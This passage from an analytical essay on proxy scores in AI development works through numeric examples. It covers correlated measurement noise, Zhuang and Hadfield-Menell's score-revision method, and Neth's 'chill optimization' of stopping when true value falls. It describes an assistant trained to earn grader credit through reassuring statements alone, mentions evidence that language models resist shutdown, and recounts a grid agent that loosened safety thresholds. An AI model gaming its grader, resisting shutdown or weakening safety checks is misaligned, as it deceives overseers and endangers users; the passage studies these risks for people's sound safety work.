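| 4 | 0.58 | 30% | 0.77 | 22% |

Repeated measurement also helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four measurements, each with a noise variance of 4, reduces the noise variance to 1, which makes adding the average to the score at full weight useful rather than harmful.

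The limit of 2 no longer holds if the noise correlates with the score. Suppose the office counts how often each assistant breaks an instruction. An assistant that completes more tasks also takes more actions, so it has more chances to break one, and the count makes it look worse than it is. The noise in M then has a negative covariance with X. If this covariance is c, and c is above −2, adding M at full weight helps only when

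ν < 1 + (1 + c)².

With c = −0.8, the limit falls from 2 to 1.04. A noise variance of 1.5 would then lower the correlation with true value to 0.62, whereas independent noise of the same size would have raised it to 0.76. Averaging repeated counts doesn't remove this error, because the error has the same direction every time. Dividing the number of broken instructions by the number of actions might remove it.

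A positive covariance is less harmful. A grader may overrate how well an assistant followed instructions when the assistant has finished the task, so the new measure partly counts completion a second time. Under these assumptions, the combined score still ranks systems better than completion alone, unless the remaining noise is large.

Training on the new measure can do much more damage. Suppose the grader gives credit when an assistant says it has respected the user's limits. Among existing assistants, such statements may be harmless noise. But suppose a developer has ten units of effort to spend on training, and each unit adds one point to X, one point to Y, or three points to M through reassuring statements alone. Training on X gives a true value of 10. Training on X + M puts all the effort into the statements and gives a score of 30 but a true value of 0. Real systems wouldn't switch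 so completely, but the risk is a good reason to try a rough measure in audits first.

### Revising the score as priorities change

All these repairs produce another fixed score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people keep revising the score. Their method depends on each attribute's sensitivity, the value that a small increase adds per unit of resources:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

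In the recommendation platform example, true value is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, so the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). If revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, the sensitivities are 0.5 and about 0.07. A small amount of resources therefore adds about seven times as much value when it goes to revenue as when it goes to well-being.

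Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough improvement in the score also improves true value if the score covers the most sensitive attributes and values them as people would with everything else at its current level. On the platform, revenue and engagement quality are the right attributes to score until all four attributes reach 5. After that, diversity and well-being become more sensitive, so the designers need to change the score or stop the system.

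This guarantee requires the system to be efficient, meaning it lowers unscored attributes only as far as necessary to raise the scored ones. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The guarantee also requires people to revise the score before the system moves too far from the state they designed it for.

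A second version of the method reaches the best possible state. In each round, people score only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds the others constant. Starting from the same state, the platform needs two rounds.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After scoring revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
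| After scoring engagement quality and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this remedy assumes away the original problem. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, yet the first round requires them to score it. To calculate sensitivities, they must know how true value changes, and the system can't hold the other attributes constant without some way to track them. People who could do all this might not need a proxy. The proof also uses the compactness assumption, which Neth rejects.

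The objection is decisive for competences that nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are only expensive to measure. A developer can't pay experts to judge each of a million training attempts, but it may be able to pay them to examine a hundred outputs a month. That could show which competence most needs attention, even if it doesn't give exact sensitivities. The mathematical guarantee would no longer apply, but the developer would still have a reason to revise the score. Neth himself accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid the harm.

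### Stopping when the real outcome falls

Neth's own suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", requires less information. People build the best score they can, optimise it, and stop if true value starts to fall. Then they look for a better score and start again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, not by how much or which competence is responsible. The method doesn't guarantee improvement, because true value might fall from the beginning, but it limits the damage.

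How well it works depends on how soon people notice that true value is falling. Suppose the platform's designers keep revenue and engagement quality as the score, and each step of optimisation raises both by 0.5. True value rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when both reach 5, and starts to fall at the next step.

| Delay before the designers learn of the fall | Level of each scored attribute when they stop | True value |
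|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 19.9 |
| One step | 6 | 19.5 |
| Two steps | 6.5 | 18.6 |
| Three steps | 7 | 16.0 |

A delay of three steps eliminates the whole gain. Noise makes the delay longer because true value changes little near its peak. The first step past the peak lowers true value by only 0.1 points, which is probably too small a drop for a rough measure to detect, while the step from 6.5 to 7 lowers it by 2.6.

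People may also misread the signal to stop. Neth points out that true value can fall for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a natural disaster or someone else's hostile actions, and stopping would then abandon a useful score. Growing resources can lead to the opposite mistake by hiding the loss of a competence, so that the signal never comes.

A late signal is less serious if people can undo the change. A developer that saves earlier versions of a model can return to one, and if it discovers the problem before release, it loses only the cost of the extra training. After release, it can withdraw the model but can't undo the harm to users. Neth adds that the method assumes AI systems will let people switch them off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

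Stopping fails completely when the first visible fall in true value is the disaster itself. In the thought experiment about the electricity grid, the agent loosened the safety thresholds, and outages became less frequent. Anyone watching the results would have seen steady improvement until the catastrophic blackout. An engineer could have discovered the danger much earlier by inspecting the thresholds, which neither the score nor the recent results reflected.
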